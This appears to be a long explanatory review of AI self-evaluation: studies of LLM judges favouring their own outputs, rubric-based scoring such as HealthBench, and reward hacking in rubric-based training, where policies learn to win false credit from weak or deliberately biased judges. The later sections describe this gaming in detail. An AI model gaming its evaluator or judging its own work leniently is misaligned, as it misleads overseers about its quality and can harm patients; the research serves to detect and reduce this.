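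Wu and Raghunathan call it "an open question" whether this works for open-ended tasks, which would need a substitute for the reference solution. For a condolence letter, the substitute could be an editor's revision of the model's draft, or a letter that the family received and kept. By comparing its draft with either one, a model might detect that its opening is about the company, while the other letter's opening is about the father.

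But two good letters can differ in almost every sentence, whereas a difference from a correct proof suggests where an error might be. If the reference were one of the two edits of the library essay, the model might learn to treat the opening memory in the other edit as a fault. Several references would help, because the model could focus on features that appear in none of them. It would help more if an editor marked which changes were corrections and which were preferences.

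Step 4 has a further difficulty. The trained checker can do without a reference because an invalid step is invalid whoever reads it. But a mention of prayer may comfort one family and offend another, and the checker can't learn which from other families' letters alone. It would also need to know something about the recipient. With that information, it might learn to recognize faults that bother many readers, such as clichés or misplaced emphasis, and find them in new letters.

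### When a model's own verdict was informative

Self-evaluation was most informative when the model directly compared several noticeably different drafts, and stating what to look for also helped. Absolute scores worked better for criteria that a judge could nearly check, such as whether a reply lists side effects, than for qualities such as the clarity of a plot. They were also informative for factual questions when the model did not share a common misconception about the answer. Models needed a reference solution to find faults in work on difficult tasks, at least during training.

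A developer choosing among condolence letters can easily meet some of these conditions by asking for drafts that take different approaches and having the model compare them on criteria that bereaved people have suggested. The letter the model picks would probably be better than one picked at random. Sending every letter that the model scores 8 or higher would be much harder to justify, because nothing links that score to what a family would think of the letter.

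A direct test of the premise for subjective work would have a model rank its own drafts, then have the people they were written for rank the same drafts. None of these experiments did this. Motwani and colleagues used GPT-5.2 in place of readers to measure the gap, and their human annotators compared a trained model with an untrained one, which tests the training as a whole. If a model wrote eight letters for each of a few hundred recipients, researchers could measure how much better the recipients find the letter it chooses than an average one, and whether the model does worse for some families than for others.

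## Whether models favour their own outputs

Suppose a hospice asks a model to compare 100 pairs of condolence letters, each with one letter by the model and one by an experienced volunteer, and the model chooses its own 70 times. The model may be favouring its own work. It may also be the better writer, in which case most of those choices are correct, or it may be a poor judge that would have chosen the same weak letters whoever had written them. Researchers have to rule out the other two explanations before they can call the result self-preference.

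### Recognising and preferring one's own text

Much of the research on this question goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which studied summaries of news articles. Models such as GPT-4 tended to prefer their own summaries, and models that were better at recognising their own text tended to prefer it more strongly. *Manipulating self preference in LLMs* notes that models have favoured their own summaries even when human judges saw no difference in quality.

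This link suggested that a model might recognise its own text and rate it more highly for that reason. If so, a model overseeing a copy of itself could be lenient towards it. But recognition and preference could also rise together without one causing the other. For instance, a distinctive style would make a model's text easier for it to recognise, and might also be a style the model rates highly.

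A model can favour its own answers without recognising them. A comment on *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a forum post about the paper, describes a hypothetical case in which one model answers a subjective multiple-choice question and another marks the answer. The marker in effect answers the question itself and checks whether the two answers match. Two copies of the same model will agree more often than two different models, so the marker will approve more answers from a copy of itself. The same would happen if a person answered the question and marked their own answer a few days later.

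### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate deserved votes from undeserved ones with three quantities. Acc is how often the model's answer really is better than the one it faces. LSP (legitimate self-preference) is how often the model chooses its own answer when that answer is better, and ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is how often it does so when its answer is worse. The model then chooses itself in Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP of all comparisons. Subtracting Acc, the share it deserved to win, leaves

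bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first term is credit the model gave itself without earning it, and the second is merit it failed to recognise.

Suppose the hospice's model wrote the better letter in 60 of the 100 pairs. It chose its own letter in 90% of those 60 pairs and in 40% of the other 40, for a total of 54 + 16 = 70. The bias is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.10, because the model chose its own letter in 10 more pairs than the 60 in which it wrote the better one.

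A bias of zero does not mean the model judges well. If it had chosen its own letter in only 15% of the pairs where that letter was worse, the two terms would cancel, but 12 of its 100 verdicts would still be wrong. The bias also depends on how well the model writes. If it kept its original judging habits but wrote the better letter in 90 pairs, its bias would be −0.05 and it would seem to underrate itself. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on ILSP, which measures how often a model chooses its own answer when it should not.

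### A control for poor judgment

Even a high ILSP does not prove favouritism, because a model's worse answers tend to come from questions it finds hard. A model that cannot solve a problem often struggles to tell which of two solutions is right, and may choose the wrong one whoever wrote it.

Roytburg and colleagues added a control for errors a judge would make no matter who wrote the answer. Whenever the judge's own answer had lost to a reference answer, they found another model's answer that had lost to the same reference, and had the judge compare each losing answer with the reference. If a judge chooses its own losing answer 40% of the time and the other model's 36% of the time, only the extra 4 points can be self-preference.

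They applied the control to repeats of four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries, with 37,448 comparisons in all. They used a program or an answer key to determine the better answer where possible, and other models for open-ended work.

On average, the control removed 89.6% of the rate at which judges chose their own worse answers, although the paper's abstract could be read as saying that 89.6% of the effect remained. The figure matches the average proportional fall across 50 combinations of model and task, which exclude the news summaries. In those 50 results, judges chose their own worse answer about 39% of the time, only about 5 points more often than they chose another model's worse answer. About half of the results remained statistically significant after the control.

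The averages differ considerably by task:

| Task | Judge chose its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 39% | +2.0 |
| Code | 33% | +4.4 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 49% | +6.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 33% | −2.5 |
| Translation | 32% | +4.8 |
| Open-ended requests | 38% | +6.6 |
| Questions that invite misconceptions | 35% | +11.0 |
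| News summaries | 48% | −20.7 |

Models' preference for their own outputs nearly disappeared in mathematics, but more of it remained on open-ended requests. It also persisted on multiple-choice questions, so it does not depend only on how easily someone can check the work. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the models judging those answers may have been responding to persuasive styles they had learned in training.

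The negative figure for news summaries would mean that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred other models' inferior summaries to their own inferior ones. That would reverse the 2024 finding, but the control was probably not a fair match. The models standing in for GPT-4 included Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, which are newer and may have written better summaries. The control requires only that both summaries lose to the reference, so one may be much worse than the other. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is worse for subjective tasks. Their overall findings held when they restricted the control to models of similar ability, or to answers that were wrong in the same way.

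Larger models often showed more self-preference. On open-ended requests, Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed none after the control. The excess was 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. These are old models, but the trend gives no reason to expect self-preference to disappear with scale.

The control traces most of the problem to the judge's inability to tell better work from worse, rather than to self-preference, but the 89.6% offers a developer only limited reassurance. If a wrong answer wins because the judge misunderstands the question, training would still reinforce it.

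### Choosing between answers of equal quality

A model's consistent preference for its own answers is easier to interpret when the answers being compared are equally good, because neither deserves to win. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 mostly open-ended requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

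Each of the 20 models then saw its own answer paired with an equal one, once in each order. Yang and colleagues counted a vote only if the model chose the same answer both times. They compared this rate with a baseline from pairs in which the judge had written neither answer:

self-preference = rate of choosing its own answer − rate of choosing a given answer by another model

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a large model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, 30.7 points above a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% of pairs, 22.9 points below a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral.

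More capable models were not reliably less biased. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the difference in quality was large. Six of these favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured other models' by more than 8 points, and three were closer to neutral. Even two versions of DeepSeek-V3 differed by 20 points. A developer who picks the most capable model as a judge still has to measure its bias separately.

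The scores behind these pairs are less precise than the 0.25 threshold implies. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer. Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable, since the researchers had picked close cases, but in some of the "equal" pairs one answer must be better than the other.

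Yang and colleagues also intend the baseline to remove any general taste for a certain style or length, but it cannot. They count each pair of outside answers twice, once from the side of each answer, so the baseline equals half the rate at which the judge chooses consistently, whatever its taste. A judge that likes short answers and writes short answers will still appear to favour itself. Whether that is a bias depends on what the readers like. If they also want short answers, the 0-to-10 scores that rated the pair equal were wrong.

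### Why GPT-5 could be accurate and lenient at once

With objective criteria, there is a fact about whether the judge is wrong. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models mark their own work and each other's, one criterion at a time. In the coding part, each criterion was a test that the program had to pass, and the judge had to decide from the code whether it did. They calculated a ratio for each judge:

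ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

On code, most of the judges were more lenient towards their own programs than towards those of unrelated models. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs failed, or 38.0%. This was 20 times its rate for unrelated models' programs, which was 1.9%.

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It gave about 68,000 verdicts, so its 128 mistakes about its own code were roughly 0.2% of the total. Most verdicts concerned other models' code, and most of GPT-5's own code passed. High overall accuracy can therefore hide a serious weakness in judging the few failures that matter most when a model checks its own work.

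More accurate judges can also reach higher ratios. A judge that passes 1.9% of other models' failures would have a ratio of 53 if it passed all its own, but a judge that passes half of other models' failures can't exceed 2. Gemma 3 12B passed about 60% of failures whoever had written the code, so its ratio was 0.97. The ratio is therefore a poor way to tell which of two judges is more biased. Llama 4 Maverick passed 78% of its own failures and 58% of unrelated models', a gap of 20 points, but its ratio was only 1.34. Qwen 3 4B had a smaller gap of 16 points and a higher ratio of 2.21.

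Models that are better at programming make subtler mistakes, which accounts for some of GPT-5's leniency. When Pombal and colleagues considered only tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed, the ratio fell to between 5.5 and 12.3, depending on the other model. Part of the effect therefore remains, as it did in some of Roytburg and colleagues' results. But the control is imperfect, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, one obvious and the other well hidden.

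Other judges also struggled to spot GPT-5's failures. GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, wrongly passed about 30% of them, compared with 20% of its own. Recognising its own code can't explain this, because GPT-5 wrote the code. Perhaps the two models share misconceptions, or GPT-5's mistakes are hard to spot. GPT-5 may also have repeated its own misconceptions when marking, which would have the same effect as favouritism for someone relying on the verdict.

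On simpler instructions, such as writing without commas, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and most were statistically indistinguishable from 1. Self-preference on these instructions was much stronger when a judge chose between two answers than when it marked one answer against criteria or gave it a score. Pombal and colleagues suggest that seeing two texts side by side makes it easier for a model to pick out its own.

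This is consistent with the success of comparisons in choosing among a model's own stories. When a model compares eight of its own drafts, a preference for its own work gives none of them an advantage. To compare the model's letter with a volunteer's, the hospice would do better to have the model mark each letter separately against the same criteria, or to use another judge.

### Medical replies and ratios below 1

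HealthBench's medical replies have no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues treated the majority verdict of five model judges as correct. They compared each judge's scores with the panel's and adjusted for how generous the judge was in general. Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100 and GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6. These differences would be enough to change the ranking of closely matched models.

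Some of Gemma's 10.9 points may reflect a quality that model judges in general overrate. Six other judges also overrated Gemma by 3 to 5 points, and four of those judges came from other companies.

Five of the twelve judges had ratios below 1 on HealthBench, meaning they passed a smaller share of their own failures than of unrelated models' failures. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest ratio, at 0.71, followed by Llama 4 Scout at 0.80. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3 4B scored between 0.90 and 0.96, though Sonnet's result was compatible with 1.

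A model can have a low ratio because its replies are weak, even if it doesn't judge itself more harshly than others. Even a lenient judge will detect obvious failures, such as never mentioning a dangerous symptom, but it will more often miss the subtler failures in other models' replies. This seems to explain Claude Haiku 4.5's low ratio, which rose from 0.90 to 1.13 when Pombal and colleagues compared it only with models whose replies were of similar quality. It does not explain the Llama models' ratios, which barely changed.

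The panel also hides some self-preference, because a model's mistake counts only if most of the panel does not share it. GPT-oss-120B, one of the five panel members, had a ratio of 1.00 with the full panel and 1.26 without its own vote. Removing its vote also raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67. Removing the Llama member barely changed the Llama models' ratios, so these models may really be stricter with themselves. Yang and colleagues similarly found that Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers over their own.

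Judges seem to favour their own replies more on some HealthBench subjects than on others. The odds of a judge wrongly favouring its own reply rose more on criteria about emergency referrals and on those about communicating with patients. The estimate for communication is very imprecise, with an odds ratio that could lie between about 1.1 and 38. The odds were also about 8% higher on criteria that described a fault, such as being too wordy, than on criteria that described a virtue.

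### Does recognition cause the preference?

Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models, acting as judges, to guess whether they had written each output. On code, when the judges recognised their own failed work, they were 1.88 times as likely to pass it as they were to pass failed work by unrelated models. When they did not recognise it, they were 0.72 times as likely. The difference was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 when they recognised the work and 0.78 when they did not) and on simple instructions (1.16 and 1.09).

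This fits the link that Panickssery and colleagues reported, but a judge may instead guess that it wrote a program because the program looks right to it, and pass the program for the same reason. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell the judge different things about who wrote the program while keeping the text the same.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared judges' rankings with and without the name of the model that wrote each answer. Without names, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Showing the names reduced this self-preference by about 8%, when it should have increased if knowing the author were the cause. The judges may already have recognised their own answers, or they may have preferred the content whoever wrote it. Either way, hiding the models' names would do little to prevent self-preference.

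Another possible cause is familiarity. A model may favour text it finds predictable, and its own text is usually the most predictable to it. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing a judge's own outputs with other models' outputs that the judge found about equally predictable. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on code, but 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on simple instructions. So familiarity does not fully explain the result on code, but it could account for most of the small effect elsewhere.

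If models favour text because it is familiar, a model ranking its own drafts could also favour those that use its usual phrases, and this could influence training. None of these experiments tested this, because they compared a model's work with other models' work.

Models may also favour other models from the same developer. GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to pass GPT-oss-120B's coding failures as those of unrelated models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, so similar behaviour may matter more than a shared developer. Family effects look weaker on subjective work. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often judges preferred feedback from smaller models in their own family. Compared with the other judges, the Gemma judge preferred its family's feedback 3.8 points more often,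 the Llama judge 2.6 points more often, and the Qwen judge 2.8 points less often.

### Panels and other remedies

On a panel, each judge has only one vote it can use to favour its own work. Pombal and colleagues formed a panel from the largest model from each of five developers and took the majority verdict. On code, GPT-5's ratio fell from 20 to 4.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On simple instructions, the panel made no clear difference, perhaps because there was little self-preference to remove.

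The remaining 4.2 cannot come from one judge's vote alone. A majority of five needs three votes, so whenever the panel wrongly passed GPT-5's code, at least two judges from other developers, with no work of their own to favour, had passed it too. Pombal and colleagues also found that the judges shared some errors, which limits any panel. On tests that every model had failed, the judges agreed on which ones to pass more often than chance would predict. Discarding criteria on which the judges disagreed also reduced self-preference, but doing so would be risky for condolence letters, because tone and religious language are likely to divide judges and may also matter most to the family.

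Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won most of these won overall. They tested four models with strong self-preference, and the bias fell by 31.5% on average. It fell by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the average reduction for the other three must have been less than 20%. Judging each criterion separately makes it harder for one appealing feature to decide the whole verdict, but it would not help if the judge preferred its own style on all five.

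Giving judges more room to reason did not reliably reduce self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that having judges explain a verdict before giving it reduced self-preference in some models and increased it in others, particularly Qwen models. Yang and colleagues also saw it rise in some cases. When Pombal and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 more reasoning on simple instructions, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. Part of that increase could be arithmetic, because catching more of other models' failures shrinks the ratio's denominator.

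Detailed criteria do not reliably remedy self-preference either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, removing them did not weaken the preference, so it did not depend on a loose standard.

### When favouring oneself is a matter of taste

On subjective work, the evidence for self-preference is weaker and mixed. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), GPT-oss-120B rated its own summaries within 1.5 points of the ratings from three other judges, and usually lower. The experiment had only one model judging its own work and could have missed a small effect. The summaries were also similar in length, which removes one cue that might lead a model to rate its own work higher.

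The bigger difficulty is that there is no correct answer to compare the ratings with. When a judge rates its own medical reply higher than a panel does, either rating could be closer to what patients want. A model whose preferences differ from the panel's will usually write to its own preferences, so it will look biased even if it applies them equally to everyone's work. Suppose the hospice's model prefers and writes plain letters, while three other judges prefer ornate ones. The model will rate its own letters higher than they do, but it would also rate a volunteer's plain letter higher than they do.

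Researchers can distinguish a judge's taste from favouritism towards its own outputs by changing its taste separately from the author of the text. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, did something close to this with models trained to have different characters. The judges read identical stories, and their scores varied with their trained character. They only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family. Judges were also no better at recognising an author's character when the author came from their own family.

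Developers now train their models' characters deliberately, so their decisions partly shape what a model prefers when it judges. If Garg's result carries over to letters, a model trained to be warm might mark down a restrained letter, whether or not it wrote the letter itself. Tests for self-preference would not detect this, and a family that wanted restraint would still receive the warmer letter.

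## Rubrics as a substitute for an answer key

A rubric lists what a judge is supposed to reward, so a family that wants a restrained letter could object to what is on the list, which it can't do with preferences the judge acquired in training. The rubric turns a request to rate a letter or a medical reply into separate yes-or-no questions, and developers can add up the answers to get a score for training. Whether that score can replace an answer key depends on how accurately the judge applies the rubric and on what the rubric leaves out.

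### From a list of criteria to a score

Suppose a woman writes late at night that her heart has been skipping beats all week. She takes thyroid tablets, drinks a lot of coffee and fears she is about to have a heart attack. A doctor writes six criteria for a good reply and weights them by importance. A judge then marks two replies.

| Criterion | Weight | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
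| Says that extra beats are common and usually harmless | 5 | met | met |
| Names chest pain and fainting as reasons to call an ambulance | 8 | met | met |
| Advises seeing a doctor if the problem continues | 5 | met | met |
| Lists at least three common triggers | 4 | not met | met |
| Acknowledges her fear | 3 | met | met |
| Avoids giving a firm diagnosis | 5 | met | met |

The score is a weighted sum, divided by the total so that rubrics of different lengths are comparable:

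score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

The short reply scores 26 out of 30, or 87%. It mentions only one trigger, her coffee. The long reply scores 100%, but it runs to 900 words, puts the warning signs near the end and advises her to take an extra thyroid tablet to steady her heart. That advice is dangerous, because too much thyroid hormone can cause palpitations. No criterion covers the tablets, so training on this score would make replies like the long one more likely.

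The doctor could add a criterion, with a weight of 5, that the reply contains no false medical claims. The short reply would then score 89% and the long one 86%. The gap is small because, in a weighted sum, a reply with a dangerous error loses only the points for the criterion it violates, and the long reply makes up most of those points by listing triggers.

### HealthBench and its physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the best-known rubric collection of this kind. It has 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by 262 physicians. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused 41,180 of the criteria to grade Google's AI summaries. By its count, 28,962 of these describe something a reply should contain and 12,218 describe something it should avoid.

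OpenAI compared a model's verdicts with physicians' verdicts on the 34 consensus criteria. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising criteria a reply meets and criteria it fails. Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians agree with each other at roughly the same level. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, but a judge that marked every criterion as met would score only about 0.44. On a small sample of the English data, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, found that model judges scored 0.667 to 0.674, slightly below the 0.728 between physicians. *MeditronFO* had found a model slightly ahead. None of these comparisons covers the tens of thousands of criteria that each apply to only one conversation.

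More precise criteria might not make physicians agree much more often. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion being judged explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Physicians disagreed about every group of criteria, including in 30% of cases about whether a reply should have asked for more context and in 19% of cases about whether it expressed the right amount of uncertainty.

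### Training on rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model as well as to test it. Working from a reference answer, stronger models wrote an average of 7.5 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Qwen2.5-7B, the small open model being trained, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

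The judge either marked each criterion separately, with the marks combined in a weighted sum, or read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better overall. Relative to training on ratings given without a rubric, it raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% and accuracy on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions by up to 7%. Using one generic list for every question worked less well because it left out criteria specific to each question. However, Motwani and colleagues later got good results from a fixed list by introducing its criteria one at a time.

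A further experiment on HealthBench shows where the improvement came from:

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Criteria physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Most of the gain came from showing the judge a good answer. Having the model turn that answer into criteria added about four more points, and those criteria worked as well as the physicians'.

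GPT-4o-mini judged the replies both during training and in the main HealthBench test, so some of the improvement could come from replies that this judge overrates. The science questions avoid this problem because they have an answer key, but the gain on them was much smaller. Gunjal and colleagues also found that the HealthBench score was 37.2% with or without the pitfall criteria. They suggest that models are bad at writing such criteria because it requires predicting how an answer will go wrong.

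Rubrics can also help when an answer key exists. In mathematics, a check of the final answer will accept a correct answer reached through bad reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise the faulty steps.

### Criteria a model writes for itself

Reference answers and physicians are expensive, so Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, had the model produce its own reference and its own rubric:

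1. The policy writes eight replies to a question.
2. A frozen copy of the original model combines them into one reference reply.
3. The frozen copy writes at least five yes-or-no criteria that describe the reference.
4. GPT-4o checks the eight replies against the criteria, and each reply's reward is the share it meets.

The eight replies tend to differ where the model is unsure, and the combined reply can take a warning sign from one and a trigger from another. Three small open models improved on HealthBench by up to 30% relative to their starting scores. The self-written criteria worked about as well as the physicians' criteria for two of the models, and for all three they worked better than asking GPT-4o whether a reply matched the reference.

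The models wrote their own criteria, but GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did the marking in both training and the test. The experiment therefore supports self-written criteria more than self-evaluation as a whole. Gunjal and colleagues have similar evidence. When a model about the size of their policy wrote the criteria without a reference answer, the trained policy scored 31.9%, roughly three quarters of the way from the score without a rubric to the score with the physicians' criteria.

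Self-written criteria can also repeat the model's omissions and errors. If none of the eight replies mentions the woman's thyroid tablets, the reference probably won't either, and no criterion will cover them. If the reference recommends an extra tablet, a criterion may even require that advice. Combining replies sometimes corrects a shared mistake, but on mathematics problems Jayalath and colleagues found that combining eight wrong answers produced a right one only about 1% of the time.

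### False credit from weak judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of how training can exploit a rubric. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the work better. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with machine-written rubrics. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge and another with a strong judge.

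A panel of three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the training judges' verdicts but took no part in training. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

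| Training judge | Medical criteria falsely credited | Science criteria falsely credited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. The medical model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% on HealthBench and then fell to 27.7%, while the one trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

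Mahmoud and colleagues had models sort 53,447 false credits by cause. The causes are easy to picture with the reply to the woman with palpitations:

- The judge accepted part of what a criterion required (36.0%). The reply mentions chest pain but not fainting.
- The judge treated something unstated as if the reply had said it (34.6%). The reply says to get help "if things get worse", and the judge assumes this covers fainting.
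- The judge accepted a loose match (29.4%). The reply discusses palpitations but never says that extra beats are usually harmless.

The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, and the mix of mistake types was nearly the same.

The researchers also found a way to detect the problem without paying for a panel. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write replies, and measured how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. Successful training should raise that likelihood. With the weak judge, this measure stopped improving at about the time the panel's scores peaked, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop training.

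### When the rubric itself leaves something out

The strong judge applied the medical rubrics fairly accurately, but the replies got worse in ways the rubrics did not measure. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare replies from the trained and original models on 500 medical questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

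The judges without the rubric rated the model on a scale from 1 to 7. After training, its rating rose from 4.56 to 5.63 for completeness, but fell from 4.85 to 4.00 for factual correctness, from 5.71 to 2.80 for conciseness and from 4.91 to 3.89 overall. Its replies nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims, apparently because they contained more claims of every kind.

The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things a reply should contain and 8.6% to errors and other things it should avoid. After training, the model met 42.5% of the content criteria, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding faults than before. This suggests that the rubrics' emphasis on content caused the decline, though the researchers did not test that by changing the weights.

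The judges without a rubric still had instructions to rate five qualities, including conciseness, and to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, accurate reply. The experiment therefore compares two written standards, and the comparison involved no patients or physicians. A reader who wants every detail might prefer the rubric's standard for length but would be less likely to accept the extra errors.

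HealthBench's physician-written criteria give more weight to faults (22.5%), and the conflict was milder on its questions. The trained model's rubric score rose by about ten points, while its overall rating without the rubric fell by 0.24. The gains on HealthBench in the other experiments could have come with a similar small decline that the rubric scores don't show.

So a bad reply can score well either because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric is incomplete. A judge might accept "if things get worse" as a warning about fainting, a mistake that a more careful judge would catch. But even a flawless judge would give full marks to the reply that recommends an extra thyroid tablet, because nothing in the rubric covers tablets. Researchers can look for misapplication by having a different judge apply the same rubric. To look for omissions, they can have the original judge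 grade the replies without the rubric.

A stronger judge also reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Preventing the rest of the fall probably requires better criteria, which are hard to write. A doctor can list the facts a reply needs, but not every way it might mislead. A general rule against false claims covers many of those ways, but then the judge has to check every sentence, which is the difficult task the rubric was supposed to break up.

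### Planted biases

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's biases the policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced known biases by adding a bonus to the judge's score whenever a reply had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a certain layout, and phrases of blessing or self-praise. They could then track the score with and without the bonus.

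Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and task, starting between steps 68 and 478. It found a feature sooner if that feature had tended to accompany good replies early in training. It did not learn to exploit the bonus for phrases of blessing in replies to detailed instructions or for a set layout in health replies. The researchers think these features may have been too rare for the model to discover in the time available.

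Ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8% to 47.4%, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1%. The bonus was large and deliberate, so the experiment shows how hacking develops when a judge favors self-praise, not how common such biases are.

### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same target every time, and machine-written criteria can be strange. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints the rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. A parent needs a sentence saying that it mostly happens between the ages of one and four. The rubric's 16 criteria include requirements for a section titled "Upper Age Limit", the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and two medical terms that must each appear at least twice.

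Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't raise the score on steps that omit that criterion. They score all replies to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable, and they still use the full rubric for tests.

Suppose one reply leads another by 10 points on a single criterion, and a third leads that same reply by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 5 points. But the lead on one criterion is either 0 or 10, with a standard deviation of 5, while the lead spread over ten criteria has a standard deviation of only about 1.6. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvement. The researchers offer this as a motivation for the method, but do not claim to have shown that it explains the results.

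They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about twenty times as much, to check progress on separate test questions. When they dropped no criteria, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing. Late in training, dropping half the criteria raised the average score from Sonnet from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

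Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. With dropout, the peak score hardly changed in medicine and was about two points higher in science. A developer who could use the stronger judge would therefore have done better to stop ordinary training at its peak than to continue with dropout. Nearly all the comparisons rest on one training run per setting.

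Dropping similar criteria together helped a little more. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time, so the requirement usually survives. Dropping them as a group removes it half the time. Neither method can add a criterion that the rubric lacks, and the stronger judge also graded against rubrics, so the results mainly show that false credit fell.

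### One rule among fifty-seven

Adding rules to a rubric to cover omissions may change how a judge applies the rules already there. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 500 conversations, using 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models. The judges checked each conversation against one rule at a time, and then against all 57 together.

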